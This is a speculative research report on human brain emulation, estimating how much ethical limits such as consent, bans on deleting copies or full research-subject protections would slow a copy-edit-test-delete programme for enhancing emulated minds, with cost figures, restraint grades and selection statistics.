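# How Much Ethical Limits Would Slow the Enhancement of Emulated Minds

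## Brain emulation and the idea of improving emulated minds

A brain emulation is a software copy of a particular brain, accurate enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has built one of a human or any other animal. People have written about the possible consequences for more than thirty years, and several expect that emulated people would not stay the same. Engineers could run them faster, train them in new ways, or rewrite parts of them. Enhancement means a change of this kind that is meant to make an emulation more capable than the person it came from.

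Suppose two teams each have the same computers and a copy of the same emulated volunteer, say a good mathematician. Both want to produce a mind that is much better at mathematics than she was. One team may copy her, alter the copies and delete them at will, while the other must take account of what the copies want and how they fare. The first team will presumably finish sooner. A lead of a few months in ten years would mean that ethical limits slow the work only slightly, but a lead of decades would leave a careful developer little hope of keeping up with a careless one.

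### What an emulation needs

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original by any means, while an emulation does so by running the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or lack it. The difference matters for enhancement because an edit that imitates a drug needs the model to include what the drug acts on.

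Building an emulation requires a scan and a set of rules. The scan records which neurons connect to each other and how they connect at the synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another). With present methods, technicians chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, image the slices and trace every neuron through the stack. The rules describe how each kind of neuron responds to its inputs and how its connections change with use. Without rules for how connections change, an emulation might think for a short while, but it could not learn, so training would not improve it.

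The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared brain emulation to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program as long as she understands its language. An emulated mind would likewise work even though its makers understood little of it above the level of cells. They could run it long before they knew which changes would make it smarter, so plans for improving emulations rely heavily on trial and error.

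### The state of the field in late 2026

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists have had a wiring diagram of it since 1986, but no one has emulated it yet. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute this mostly to missing data on what the neurons do. The best recordings cover about half of them. When researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head and tracked the signals, the paths often differed from those expected from the wiring diagram, because neurons also signal to each other outside the synapses. Current worm models can reproduce a realistic zigzag crawl and some basic sensing.

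The newest result is a wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which Berg, Beckett and colleagues published in September 2026 in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date. Because the nerve cord is the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, modellers can now use the fly's own wiring to connect a simulated brain to a simulated body.

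Within days there were videos online of the fly's brain apparently playing computer games. Patrick Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and found that most of them do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The best-known one had learned a single music track and made little use of what the fly "saw". He concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". A wiring diagram gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong they are, how long a signal takes to cross, or the electrical properties of the cells on either side. One well-known fly model from 2024 works around these gaps by giving every neuron identical settings and tuning one constant for the whole brain. Schons (2026) explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the model reproduces feeding and grooming responses, but only with most of the virtual brain silenced, and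 that it does not reproduce flying or learning.

Lifelike behaviour is weak evidence that a model is faithful. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly and released a video of it moving about a virtual world, as the neuroscience news site The Transmitter reported. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest and presents the fly as a first step. Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) responded in *The digital sphinx* with a deliberately absurd model. They attached the wiring of a worm to the simulated body of a fly and trained an artificial neural network to translate between the two. The result walked very much like a fly. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to enhance an emulation by testing it, because a score can rise for reasons that have nothing to do with the emulated brain.

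Mammals are much further off. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and the largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has densely mapped is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. For humans, the nearest thing to a whole-brain model is a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China, which had the right number of neurons, 86 billion, but several times fewer synapses than a real brain. The researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan, which was far too coarse to show single cells. The simulation ran on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120th of natural speed and simulated about five minutes of brain activity.

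Schons, who led the 2025 report, guesses that a convincing mouse emulation might cost about a billion dollars in the 2030s, and the first human emulation tens of billions by the late 2040s. He calls these figures optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher and the first human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, assembled from data on many brains. Emulating one identifiable volunteer, with her memories and character, would be a further step.

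### Three ways to improve an emulated mind

The simplest way to improve an emulated mind is to run it faster. Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points out that a mind running 10 per cent faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month of subjective time (time as the emulation experiences it) every year. Running faster does not improve the quality of the emulation's thinking, but it reduces the calendar time needed for any training or testing the emulation has to experience.

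Better training could also improve emulated minds. A school comparing two teaching methods has to use different pupils, and much of the difference in results comes from the pupils. With emulations, copies of the same person could take both courses from the same starting point, which would reveal small advantages that no ordinary trial could detect.

Emulations could also be improved through edits, which are direct changes to their software. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests edits that mimic the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. To imitate a drug that blocks a receptor, an engineer would weaken the matching term in the equations wherever that receptor occurs. To imitate surgery, the engineer would cut or add connections. Gene variants are harder to imitate because many of them act while the brain is growing, before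 an adult would be scanned. Sotala goes further and imagines removing the neural effects of boredom and fatigue, or adding whole new mental modules. He also warns that emulations may be harder to modify than artificial minds built to be understood. Hanson is more doubtful, and questions whether edits to such a tangled system would work at all.

An engineer can undo any of these changes by restoring a copy saved before the edit. This lets the programme recover from an experiment, but it doesn't help the version of the mind that went through it.

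### Shulman's loop

Shulman's paper is mainly about groups of emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for a shared aim. In passing it describes a method of enhancement, which later writers took up. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Save the state of one emulation, and make thousands or millions of copies from it.
2. Give the copies different training, or different edits. Each copy with its own training or edit is a variant.
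3. Test how well the variants perform.
4. Use the best of them to build the template for the next generation.
5. Delete the rest, so that their computing power is free for new copies, and start again.

One pass through these steps is a round. Rounds can be repeated, so their gains accumulate, unlike those from Shulman's other productivity tricks. One of those tricks is to save a worker at her most alert and use a fresh copy for every short task, which might multiply output several times over, but only once. For example, if each round improved performance by 2 per cent and the gains compounded, fifty rounds would multiply performance by about 2.7, and another fifty would do the same again. Nobody knows what a realistic gain per round would be, or how soon the gains would run out.

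Shulman expects most edits to leave the edited copy cognitively impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive. Some of the successful edits would work only for emulations of the same person, while others would also work for unrelated emulations.

Sotala describes much the same procedure but adds that some modifications could cause problems that appear only in the long run, so each copy would need intensive tests over an extended period. A programme can run more tests in parallel, but a copy would still have to run for a subjective year to reveal a side effect that takes that long to emerge.

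None of this strictly requires coercion. The copies Shulman describes accept deletion because they care about the group, or because they regard a near-identical copy as a continuation of themselves. Self-concerned copies, he writes, "would prefer to escape". How much ethical limits slow the loop depends a good deal on whether the two teams have volunteers whose copies would accept deletion.

### What each version would cost to run

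The loop depends on cheap copies, but on 2026 hardware they would be expensive. Schons estimates that a human-scale model would need about 20,000 graphics processors, the chips that also run AI systems. More detailed estimates from 2026 also centre on 20,000, with a range from 10,000 to 40,000. These are still rough calculations, and an AI model did much of the arithmetic. They also start from the data behind Zanichelli and colleagues' report, so their agreement with Schons is not independent confirmation.

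The number of chips needed to run an emulation depends mostly on how much memory it requires. A human brain has roughly 170 trillion synapses. If each takes 20 to 30 bytes, enough to record where it leads, how strong it is and how it is changing, the emulation needs between 3 and 5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Nvidia's H100, the usual reference point for AI chips, holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the full state would take about 40,000 to 60,000 of them. We get the central figure of 20,000 by assuming that programmers can roughly halve the memory by discarding the weakest synapses, which nobody has yet shown to be safe in a realistic brain model. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour.

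The same estimates allow for at most about five times human speed. A detailed model advances in steps of 100 microseconds of simulated time, and every chip must finish one step before any can begin the next. At five times human speed, that leaves 20 microseconds per step, of which the equations for the neurons take about 11. At ten times human speed, each step would have only 10 microseconds, which is too short for those equations alone. Older writing assumed much higher speeds. In a 1994 essay, Hanson imagined tiny emulated people living about 260 times faster than we do, on nanomechanical computers that do not exist.

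All these numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Chips are improving (Zanichelli and colleagues mention one with 288 gigabytes), and an emulation built in the 2040s would run on hardware from that decade. But if a faithful model has to track individual molecules, the cost could rise steeply. To give a sense of scale, these estimates imply that testing a thousand copies, the low end of Shulman's range, for one subjective month each at five times human speed would tie up 20 million chips for six days and cost about $5.8 billion. At such prices, keeping a failed variant running is expensive, which is the practical case for deleting it.

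### The speed gap

The unrestricted team in the opening example is free to copy the volunteer without asking her, run thousands of altered versions at once, delete the failures, and find useful edits by brute-force search, which means trying a great many without knowing in advance which will help. A restrained programme gives up some or all of these freedoms, depending on how strict its limits are. A rule that every copy must have consented is much less restrictive than a rule that no copy may ever come to harm.

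The speed gap is the time that the restrained programme needs to reach a given level of ability, divided by the time that the unrestricted one needs:

speed gap = T(restrained) ÷ T(unrestricted)

Both times are measured in clock time, and both teams start with the same emulation and the same hardware. A gap of 1 means that restraint adds no time. If the careless team takes two years and the careful one takes six, the gap is 3.

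Each programme's time is its number of rounds multiplied by their average length, so restraint can widen the gap in two ways. The restrained team has fewer variants to choose from, so it may gain less in each round and need more rounds. Its rounds may also take longer if it has to obtain consent or check on its subjects' welfare before going on. These effects multiply, so a team that needs twice as many rounds, each one and a half times as long, would take three times as long overall, a gap of 3.

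The gap also depends on the improvement sought. There might be hardly any gap for a modest improvement that good teaching alone could achieve, but it could be very large for one that depends on finding rare and lucky edits. The gap depends, too, on whether the enhanced mind has to keep the volunteer's values. If it does, the unrestricted team must also watch for value drift, an unintended change in what a mind cares about as others alter it, and both teams would spend time on slow tests for it.

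There seems to be no published estimate of the speed gap. Shulman comes closest, writing that the ability to delete failures and reuse their computing power "would be essential to make such explorations feasible". Taken literally, this would make the gap infinite for any team that refuses to delete failures, but he gives no calculation and does not consider a team that stores them instead.

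## What the ethical limits would require, from consent to full protection

The amount that ethics slows the careful team depends on which limits it accepts. If the mathematician's copies only have to agree to what happens to them, the team may still be able to run thousands and delete most of them. If each copy has the standing of a patient in a hospital trial, the team can do very little of this. Writers on the ethics of emulation hold views across this range, and some would not allow the work at all. None of them sorts the limits into levels, so this report uses the three working grades below to compare speed gaps.

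### Three grades of restraint

- Grade 1 is consent with welfare checks. The volunteer agrees before the scan, and each copy agrees before anyone trains or edits it. Staff watch over the variants and stop any test that makes one suffer. They may delete a variant that agreed to this beforehand.
- Grade 2 keeps those rules and adds two more. The team may not delete anyone, even by agreement, and there is a cap on how many copies it may make. It may store failed variants, on the assumption (which some would dispute) that storage does them no harm.
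- Grade 3 gives every variant the protection of a human research subject. A variant can leave the study at any time, and nobody may expose it to serious risk just to learn something. When the study ends, the team owes it a continuing life and the computing power to live it.

A team could justifiably ignore these limits only if it were very sure that software cannot feel anything, as some philosophers believe. Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that even a 1 per cent chance that an emulation has interests like ours would mean that harming it requires a justification. We don't let airlines or drinks companies impose risks anywhere near that high.

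Most of grade 1 follows from two rules that Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, put forward tentatively. A digital mind capable of informed consent should not work without giving it, and whoever brings a particular copy into existence must consider its welfare. (This is the same Shulman who described the enhancement loop in 2010.)

The case for allowing deletion rests on backups. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) argues briefly that while other copies of an emulation exist, deleting one is "at worst like property damage", because someone can always restore it. This is persuasive for a copy that has existed for a second, but less so for a variant that has been studying for a subjective month, because the backup contains nothing of that month. Anders Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) calls such losses "partial deaths"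 and suggests they may not be as bad as ordinary deaths. If so, deletion presumably gets worse the longer a variant has lived since its last save. This is a problem for a programme that has to run variants for a subjective year to find slow side effects.

Grade 2 responds to worries about the failures. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg said that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that "we have a duty to take care of". He said researchers might have no right to switch them off, and was unsure whether they could store them while trying to make a better version. Trial-and-error editing would produce many more people in this condition. Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving the states of early AI systems so that society can compensate them later, which is a reason to store failures instead of deleting them. They also want regulation to prevent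 the creation of digital minds whose lives would not be good enough, whether because of bad treatment or because of how the minds are built. A search in which most edits would probably impair the variant does badly by this standard, however kindly the team treats the results. On their view, two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one, so an edit that causes misery does a hundred times the harm in a hundred copies.

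The argument for grade 3 starts from how helpless an emulation is. Bartlomiej Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) counts one person as vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs, only he can provide it, and he is free to refuse. An emulation is vulnerable in this way to whoever controls its hardware. Adults consent to a similar dependence when they board a plane, but an emulation can't consent before it exists. Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child, on condition that the child carries an implant that lets one man change its personality or kill it. Accepting would be fine if the man were perfectly just and terrible if he were cruel. Real people are somewhere in between, so whether it is acceptable to create an emulation depends on how institutions make its controllers behave.

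He doubts the obvious institutions, pointing out that there is little solid evidence that the ethics boards that review research on humans protect the subjects. He would rather let emulations earn money, hire protection agencies and switch agencies when dissatisfied. Under such a system, the best variants in an enhancement programme might leave. The system would also work worst for the variants that need it most, since someone whose judgement an edit has damaged can't easily earn a living or choose a good agency.

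Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which developers might wrong an emulation: creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. Their example is Emma, whose makers assemble her from the brain scans of thousands of people and adjust her by trial and error over millions of subjective years. The makers want to make her goals safe for humans, not to enhance her, but they use much the same cycle of changes, tests and erasure. Several of the wrongs would arise in any enhancement programme, because the team creates variants for its own purposes, confines them during testing and destroys most of them. Suffering includes the distress of being confused or mentally impaired, so a failed edit may cause it even without physical pain.

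Deception is easier to avoid in some tests than in others. A variant can take a mathematics exam knowing that it is a test. But a test for value drift may only work if the variant believes the situation is real, and Shulman proposes staged situations for checking a copy's loyalties. A team that wants to preserve the volunteer's values may therefore have to choose between being honest with the variant and testing it reliably.

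Bradley and Saad think that a pleasant life later on does not cancel an earlier wrong to the same mind, and that it certainly can't compensate a different one. A good life for the successful variant therefore does nothing for the thousand failures. They also find backups inadequate, because backups reduce the risk of wrongful destruction but add to the number of minds wrongfully created. They conclude that developers should delay such systems until they have resolved these problems. This is stricter than grade 3, since a team that follows the advice enhances nobody and its speed gap is infinite for as long as it waits.

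They consider the excuse that a company that treats its emulations well will lose to one that doesn't, and reply that the excuse is self-fulfilling if every company relies on it. The temptation to use it will depend on the speed gap. With a gap of 1.1, decent treatment would delay a company by about five weeks a year and the excuse would be weak, but with a gap of 20 it would be much harder to resist.

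Moving the early experiments to emulated animals would avoid the problem of consent but not that of welfare. Sandberg's principle of analogy is to assume that an emulated mouse may feel whatever a real mouse would, and to treat it accordingly. He suggests giving it virtual painkillers or leaving out the pain system altogether. Leaving it out might make the mouse a poor guide to what an edit would do in a complete brain. Legal protection is also harder to arrange for animals. They can't hire an agency, so Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages.

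### Whether a volunteer can consent for her copies

Every grade relies on consent, but it is not obvious that the mathematician can give it. People normally accept risks for themselves. If her copy is a continuation of her, signing up for the programme is like agreeing to an operation, but if the copy is a new person, she is accepting risks on someone else's behalf.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person survives being replaced by a copy. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked them about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought or leaned towards thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer that she dies. Even those who think she survives might hesitate to say the same of a variant deleted in the loop, because the machine leaves one person who remembers everything up to the transfer, while the variant is replaced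 by a sibling without its latest memories.

The team can ask the copy for consent. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dying for possible revival, one respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of somebody enthusiastic about emulation would be enthusiastic too. The team could wake one unedited copy, explain the programme, give her a week to think, and save her state just after she says yes. Every copy started from that save would remember agreeing, so one conversation could cover a thousand copies, and this part of grade 1 would take almost no time.

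An emulation may refuse to take part in the programme that created her. The team could easily restart her from a save made before the conversation and try more persuasive explanations until one worked. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that objected to being reloaded, which would help here. The team would have to treat a refusal as final for every copy from that save, and so could lose a promising template.

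Consent to an edit is harder. In a brute-force search, the team can only tell the copy the odds, which are probably poor. Bradley and Saad argue that the standard of consent should rise when a procedure is harmful and mainly benefits others. Doctors need better evidence of consent from someone giving a kidney to a stranger than from a patient having routine treatment. By that standard, a quick yes from a newly woken copy would not be enough.

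The edit may also change the judgement that the copy uses to evaluate it. If an edit makes a variant calmer, more focused and less worried about her own future, she will probably say that she is glad she had it and would like another. That answer is hard to interpret, because the edit might have produced it even if the change wasn't good for her. Bradley and Saad raise a related "start-up problem", which is that Emma can't have consented to the process that made her willing to consent. This is less of a problem for the mathematician, who had a life and opinions before anyone edited her. But by round 50, the mind giving consent is the product of 49 rounds of changes that the team selected. The team could occasionally wake an unedited copy and show her what her successors have become. She could not consent for them, but the edits would not have influenced her opinion.

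The limits would also require a right to withdraw. A human subject can leave a drug trial and go home. If an edited variant wants to stop, the team can restore the version from before the edit, but that gives a healthy life to the earlier version and ends the edited one. An edited variant may also be unable to ask. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports a 2013 talk in which Sandberg worried about emulations who have lives not worth living or who cannot express their wishes. Advance instructions would help with severe damage. Before the edit, the copy could say what she wants done if she can no longer answer sensibly, much as people do when they expect to develop dementia.

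Advance instructions don't settle the case of a variant who is only slightly impaired, knows that she agreed to deletion, and now objects. If her objection doesn't count, grade 1 allows the team to kill people who are asking to live. Research ethics allows subjects to change their minds, so it seems right to count her objection and require the team to keep her, running or in storage. If a programme made 1,000 variants in each of fifty rounds and 5 per cent of them changed their minds, it would end up with 2,500 people it may not delete. The 5 per cent is a guess, but even grade 1, the mildest, would probably leave the team with some failed variants to look after.

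### Copies that would agree to deletion

Shulman's groups of self-sacrificing copies would remove much of this difficulty. He gives two main reasons why a copy might accept deletion. One comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as overlapping chains of memory, rather than identity. Someone who takes this view might think that being deleted and replaced by last night's copy is no worse than waking after a drunken evening with no memory of it.

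The other reason applies even to people who think deletion is death. Shulman writes that a soldier who would die for her country might be willing to do it a hundred million times, as long as other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Copies might even ask for deletion if they fear that experience will change their values. They can agree to run for a limited time before fresh copies of the original replace them.

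With such copies, the careful team could delete failures under grade 1 almost as freely as the careless one. Its speed gap would be close to 1, apart from the time taken by reviews and welfare checks. It doesn't matter much if people like this are rare, because the programme can copy the one it finds.

But being willing to die is different from being willing to suffer. Bostrom and Shulman think developers should avoid making minds that will probably lead wretched lives, even if those minds would be glad to exist, and they single out engineered consent as a danger. The team would therefore still have to stop painful tests on copies who had volunteered. Sandberg leaves open whether an emulation may volunteer for a very painful or lethal experiment when a backup is ready to replace it. Current rules on self-experimentation would forbid it, though he notes that opinions about acceptable risk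 have changed before.

Enhancement also poses a specific problem, because edits to a copy's brain can also change her willingness. An edit that makes a variant more curious or ambitious may improve her mathematics but also make her want to go on living. A badly damaged variant may be too frightened to remember why she agreed. The soldier's reasoning also weakens over time, because it depends on the surviving copies caring about what the variant cares about, and after many rounds they may not. A team relying on willing copies would have to check after each edit that they were still willing, and plan for those who weren't.

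### Selecting and training the willing

The programme would have good reason to look for people with these attitudes. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), a paper on whom to emulate first, recommends a thorough selection process and candidates of a suitable age with no brain injury or mental disorder. Shulman expects the best candidates to combine productivity with the right values and views about personal identity. An average mathematician who doesn't mind being deleted could be more useful to the programme than a brilliant one who does.

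Volunteers would also select themselves. Early scans will probably destroy the brain and may fail, so they'll attract people with a high tolerance for risk. The average edit does harm, so testing many edits on one's own copies would create many psychologically broken people, and volunteers will tend to be people who aren't horrified by this. Both effects would probably filter out cautious people, including those who would take value drift most seriously. Being relaxed about deletion is a separate trait with no obvious connection to caution.

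It is acceptable to choose willing people for dangerous work, as mountain rescue teams do, but the volunteer's calm does not help a damaged variant who no longer shares it. A volunteer untroubled by broken copies is also a poor choice to look after them, so a restrained programme should give the welfare checks to someone else.

Training is more worrying than selection. Shulman suggests that the programme could use the same experiments that improve the copies' skills to make them more willing. He notes that even someone who cares only about her own future selves has a reason to want this. If she is about to split into two people and cares equally about both, things will probably go best by her own standards if they also care equally about each other. It's hard to object to mild training of this sort if she asks for it in advance and understands what it will do.

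But staff could easily go further without meaning to. Suppose they drop variants who complain, because complaints take up time. Each new template will then come from variants who didn't complain, and after fifty rounds the copies may agree to almost anything. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent is not a reliable safeguard when somebody has engineered it, or when an unusually compliant person can copy herself into "an enormous exploited underclass". Repeated selection could create both problems by making the variants more compliant and then copying them.

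Some philosophers defend creating willing servants. Bradley and Saad discuss Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza's example of Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft designed to want, above all, to dive into the Sun and send back data. They reply that even if creating Sun Probe is acceptable, Emma's makers can't do the same, because they have no way to give her such values from the start. They have to train her, and the training begins before she endorses it. Bradley and Saad add that she should have a chance to reflect on her values and change them, after which she might no longer accept her treatment.

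A human volunteer can meet the first of these objections if she was willing before the scan, since her values then come from her own life. The objection still stands if the programme trains willingness into her copies without her request, so Grade 1 has to forbid that training and the selection of variants for docility. Even with those conditions, Grade 1 would slow enhancement much less than the other two grades, but it depends on finding at least one person who sincerely accepts deletion and whose edited copies mostly still accept it.

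The table shows what each grade leaves of the unrestricted team's four freedoms.

| Freedom | Grade 1: consent and welfare checks | Grade 2: no deletion, capped copies | Grade 3: full protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying without asking | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Running thousands of variants at once | Kept | Limited by the cap | Limited to the number the team can support for life |
| Deleting failures | Kept for variants who agreed and have not changed their minds | Lost, but the team may store them | Lost, and the team may store a variant only if she wants it |
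| Brute-force search | Kept, except for tests that cause suffering | Kept, but with fewer variants to try | Lost, because each edit needs good evidence of safety first |

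## How much speed comes from running thousands of versions at once

An unrestricted team running 10,000 variants of the mathematician at once has a hundred times as many subjects as a team capped at 100, but it probably wouldn't finish anywhere near a hundred times sooner. Some of the work has to be done in order no matter how many copies there are, and the best of 10,000 variants is usually only somewhat better than the best of 100.

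### Work that copies can't share

Suppose a job takes one person ten months. She could split nine months of the work among helpers, but the remaining month consists of steps that each depend on the one before. With 1,000 copies of her, the nine months shrink to under seven hours. The sequential steps still take a month, so the whole job goes about ten times faster.

The general rule is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967. If a fraction f of the work can run in parallel on n processors, then

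speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/n)

Sotala applies the law to digital minds, pointing out that a computer with several orders of magnitude more power might make a mind only modestly faster if the mind's thinking does not divide well among processors. The same arithmetic applies to a project that adds copies instead of processors. The table compares a team of 1,000 copies with a team of 20, and the last column shows the speed gap between them if nothing else differs.

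| Share of the work that can run in parallel | Speed-up with 20 copies | Speed-up with 1,000 copies | Speed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.05 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 9.9 | 1.4 |
| 99% | 17 | 91 | 5.4 |
| 99.9% | 20 | 500 | 25 |

If a tenth of the work has to happen in order, a team with fifty times as many copies is only 1.4 times as fast. The larger team is much faster only when almost all the work can run in parallel. Nobody knows what fraction of enhancement work can, and if it is close to all of it, small differences in that fraction greatly change how much speed the extra copies add.

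Part of the loop is clearly sequential. The team can't choose the template for round 12 until it has the results of round 11, and it can't design a follow-up to an edit until it knows what the edit did. But Amdahl's law doesn't fit the rest of the loop well, because it assumes that helpers divide a fixed job. If a thousand copies each take a different month-long course, they all finish in a month, not in 43 minutes, and the team has tried a thousand courses instead of one.

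Sotala mentions John Gustafson's 1988 reply to Amdahl, which was that in practice people with more processors take on bigger problems, and mostly the parallel part of the problem grows. Extra processors can then give a more detailed answer, even if it doesn't come sooner. For the unrestricted team, this means a wider search in each round. The time this saves depends on how much better the winner of a wide search is than the winner of a narrow one.

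### The best of a hundred and the best of ten thousand

A simple model gives a rough answer. Assume that every variant in a round differs a little from the template, that the differences follow a bell curve centred on the template's own ability, and that the team can identify the best variant without error. Statisticians have long known how far above the average the best of n draws will be. It is about 2.5 standard deviations for 100 variants, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of spread, and about two thirds of the variants would fall within one of the average.)

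Each tenfold increase in the number of variants therefore improves the best one by only 0.6 or 0.7 of a standard deviation. Very good variants are so rare under a bell curve that a much larger search finds one only slightly better.

If every round has the same spread, a team with 10,000 variants gains an expected 3.9 standard deviations a round, and a team with 100 gains 2.5. The smaller team needs about 1.5 times as many rounds to reach the same level, so a target that takes the larger team 50 rounds would take the smaller one 77. A grade 2 cap that cut the number of variants a hundredfold would cause this slowdown. Under grade 3, a team might have only as many variants as it could support for life. With 20 variants, it would gain an expected 1.9 standard deviations a round and need about twice as many rounds as a team with 10,000.

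The result assumes that the effects of edits follow a bell curve. That is reasonable if ability depends on many small influences that add up, but edits might not behave like that. If a few edits are far better than the rest, so that improvements at least twice as large are a quarter as common, the best of 10,000 would be about ten times as good as the best of 100, and a cap would slow enhancement a great deal. A large search also has more of an advantage if most edits do harm, since a small batch might then contain no improvements.

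### Lucky winners

No real team could identify the best variant without error, because it would have to rely on test scores, which partly reflect luck. If a thousand identical copies sit an exam, one will still come top, but building the next generation from her brings no improvement. Auction theorists call a related problem the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the top variant's score probably overstates her ability, and testing more variants creates more chances for extreme luck.

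Let accuracy mean the correlation between a variant's score and her true ability, from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. If both follow bell curves, the expected gain is the figure for a perfect test multiplied by the accuracy:

gain per round = accuracy × expected best of n × spread

The table gives the gain in standard deviations of true ability.

| Variants per round | Accuracy 1 | Accuracy 0.8 | Accuracy 0.5 |
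|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 1.9 |

A team that tests 100 variants at an accuracy of 0.8 does slightly better than one that tests 10,000 at 0.5, so more accurate tests could make up for a cap on copies.

Drug companies may have run into this problem. After inflation, the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Yet over the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules chemists could make in a year grew perhaps 800-fold, and from the mid-1990s to the early 2010s the cost of screening them fell about tenfold. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) tried to explain the contrast with a model much like the one above, in which each candidate drug's test score correlates to some degree with its true value. Over much of the range they examined,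 raising the correlation by 0.1 improved decisions more than screening ten times as many candidates. When the correlation was very low, screening more candidates hardly helped.

The variants follow the same pattern. With 10,000 variants, improving the accuracy from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the gain from 1.9 to 2.3, whereas increasing their number to 100,000 raises it only to 2.2. Scannell and Bosley offer their history of the drug industry as a hypothesis, and declining test quality may not be the main reason costs rose. But their point about searches for rare successes is arithmetic and doesn't depend on that history.

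The unrestricted team can improve its testing accuracy too. If it also tests at 0.8, its gain is 3.1 against the restrained team's 2.0, and the restrained team again needs 1.5 times as many rounds. Better testing speeds up the restrained team, but it narrows the gap only if the unrestricted team neglects testing.

However, accuracy takes computing power, and both teams have the same hardware. Suppose that one exam has an accuracy of 0.5, that its errors are random and average out over repeated exams, and that each team can run 10,000 exams per round. If the unrestricted team gives one exam to each of 10,000 variants, it gains 1.9. If the restrained team examines 100 variants a hundred times each, its accuracy rises to about 0.98 and it gains 2.5. The unrestricted team would do best to examine around 1,000 variants ten times each, for a gain of 2.8. On these assumptions, the restrained team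 needs only about 1.15 times as many rounds as the unrestricted team.

This depends on what the cap counts. If it counts different variants, the restrained team can run a hundred copies of each one and finish all the exams at the same time. If it counts every running copy, each variant has to take her exams one after another. A hundred one-hour exams would fill two and a half working weeks of subjective time, or three to four days by the clock at five times human speed. That delay is tolerable, but a hundred repetitions of a month-long test would take far too long.

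Repeated testing also helps only if the errors are random. Scannell and Bosley distinguish a test's reliability (whether it gives the same result twice) from its validity (whether it ranks candidates in the right order). Repeating a test can improve its reliability but not its validity. If scores on a timed algebra exam have a correlation of at most 0.6 with the ability to do original mathematics, a thousand sittings will measure exam performance very precisely but won't raise the correlation above 0.6. Adding different exams helps only if they measure something new. In the drug model, adding a test that largely duplicates an earlier one but is only weakly related to the true outcome can even make decisions worse.

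A team that observes ethical limits could work on the validity of its tests as well as any other team, since this work mainly takes thought about what to test. It would be at a disadvantage only with tests that rely on deception or severe stress.

### What economists know about adding researchers

Besides serving as test subjects, copies could work as the scientists who invent the edits and interpret the results. Economists have tried to measure how much faster research goes when more people do it. They usually assume that the rate of new ideas is proportional to research effort raised to some power. With a power of 1, twice the effort gives twice the ideas. A power below 1 means researchers get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes.

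Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined the published estimates and found an average of about 0.2. At that value, doubling the effort yields 15 per cent more new ideas, and a hundredfold increase yields 2.5 times as many. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, cites this result as evidence that research effort is hard to divide among many people.

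Recent work on rapid technological change often assumes much milder diminishing returns. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* follows the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues in assuming that the rate of new ideas grows with research effort raised to the power of three quarters, so a hundredfold increase in effort would produce ideas about 32 times as fast. The paper also considers a version in which the rate of progress is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers, so 10,000 researchers would make progress only twice as fast as 100.

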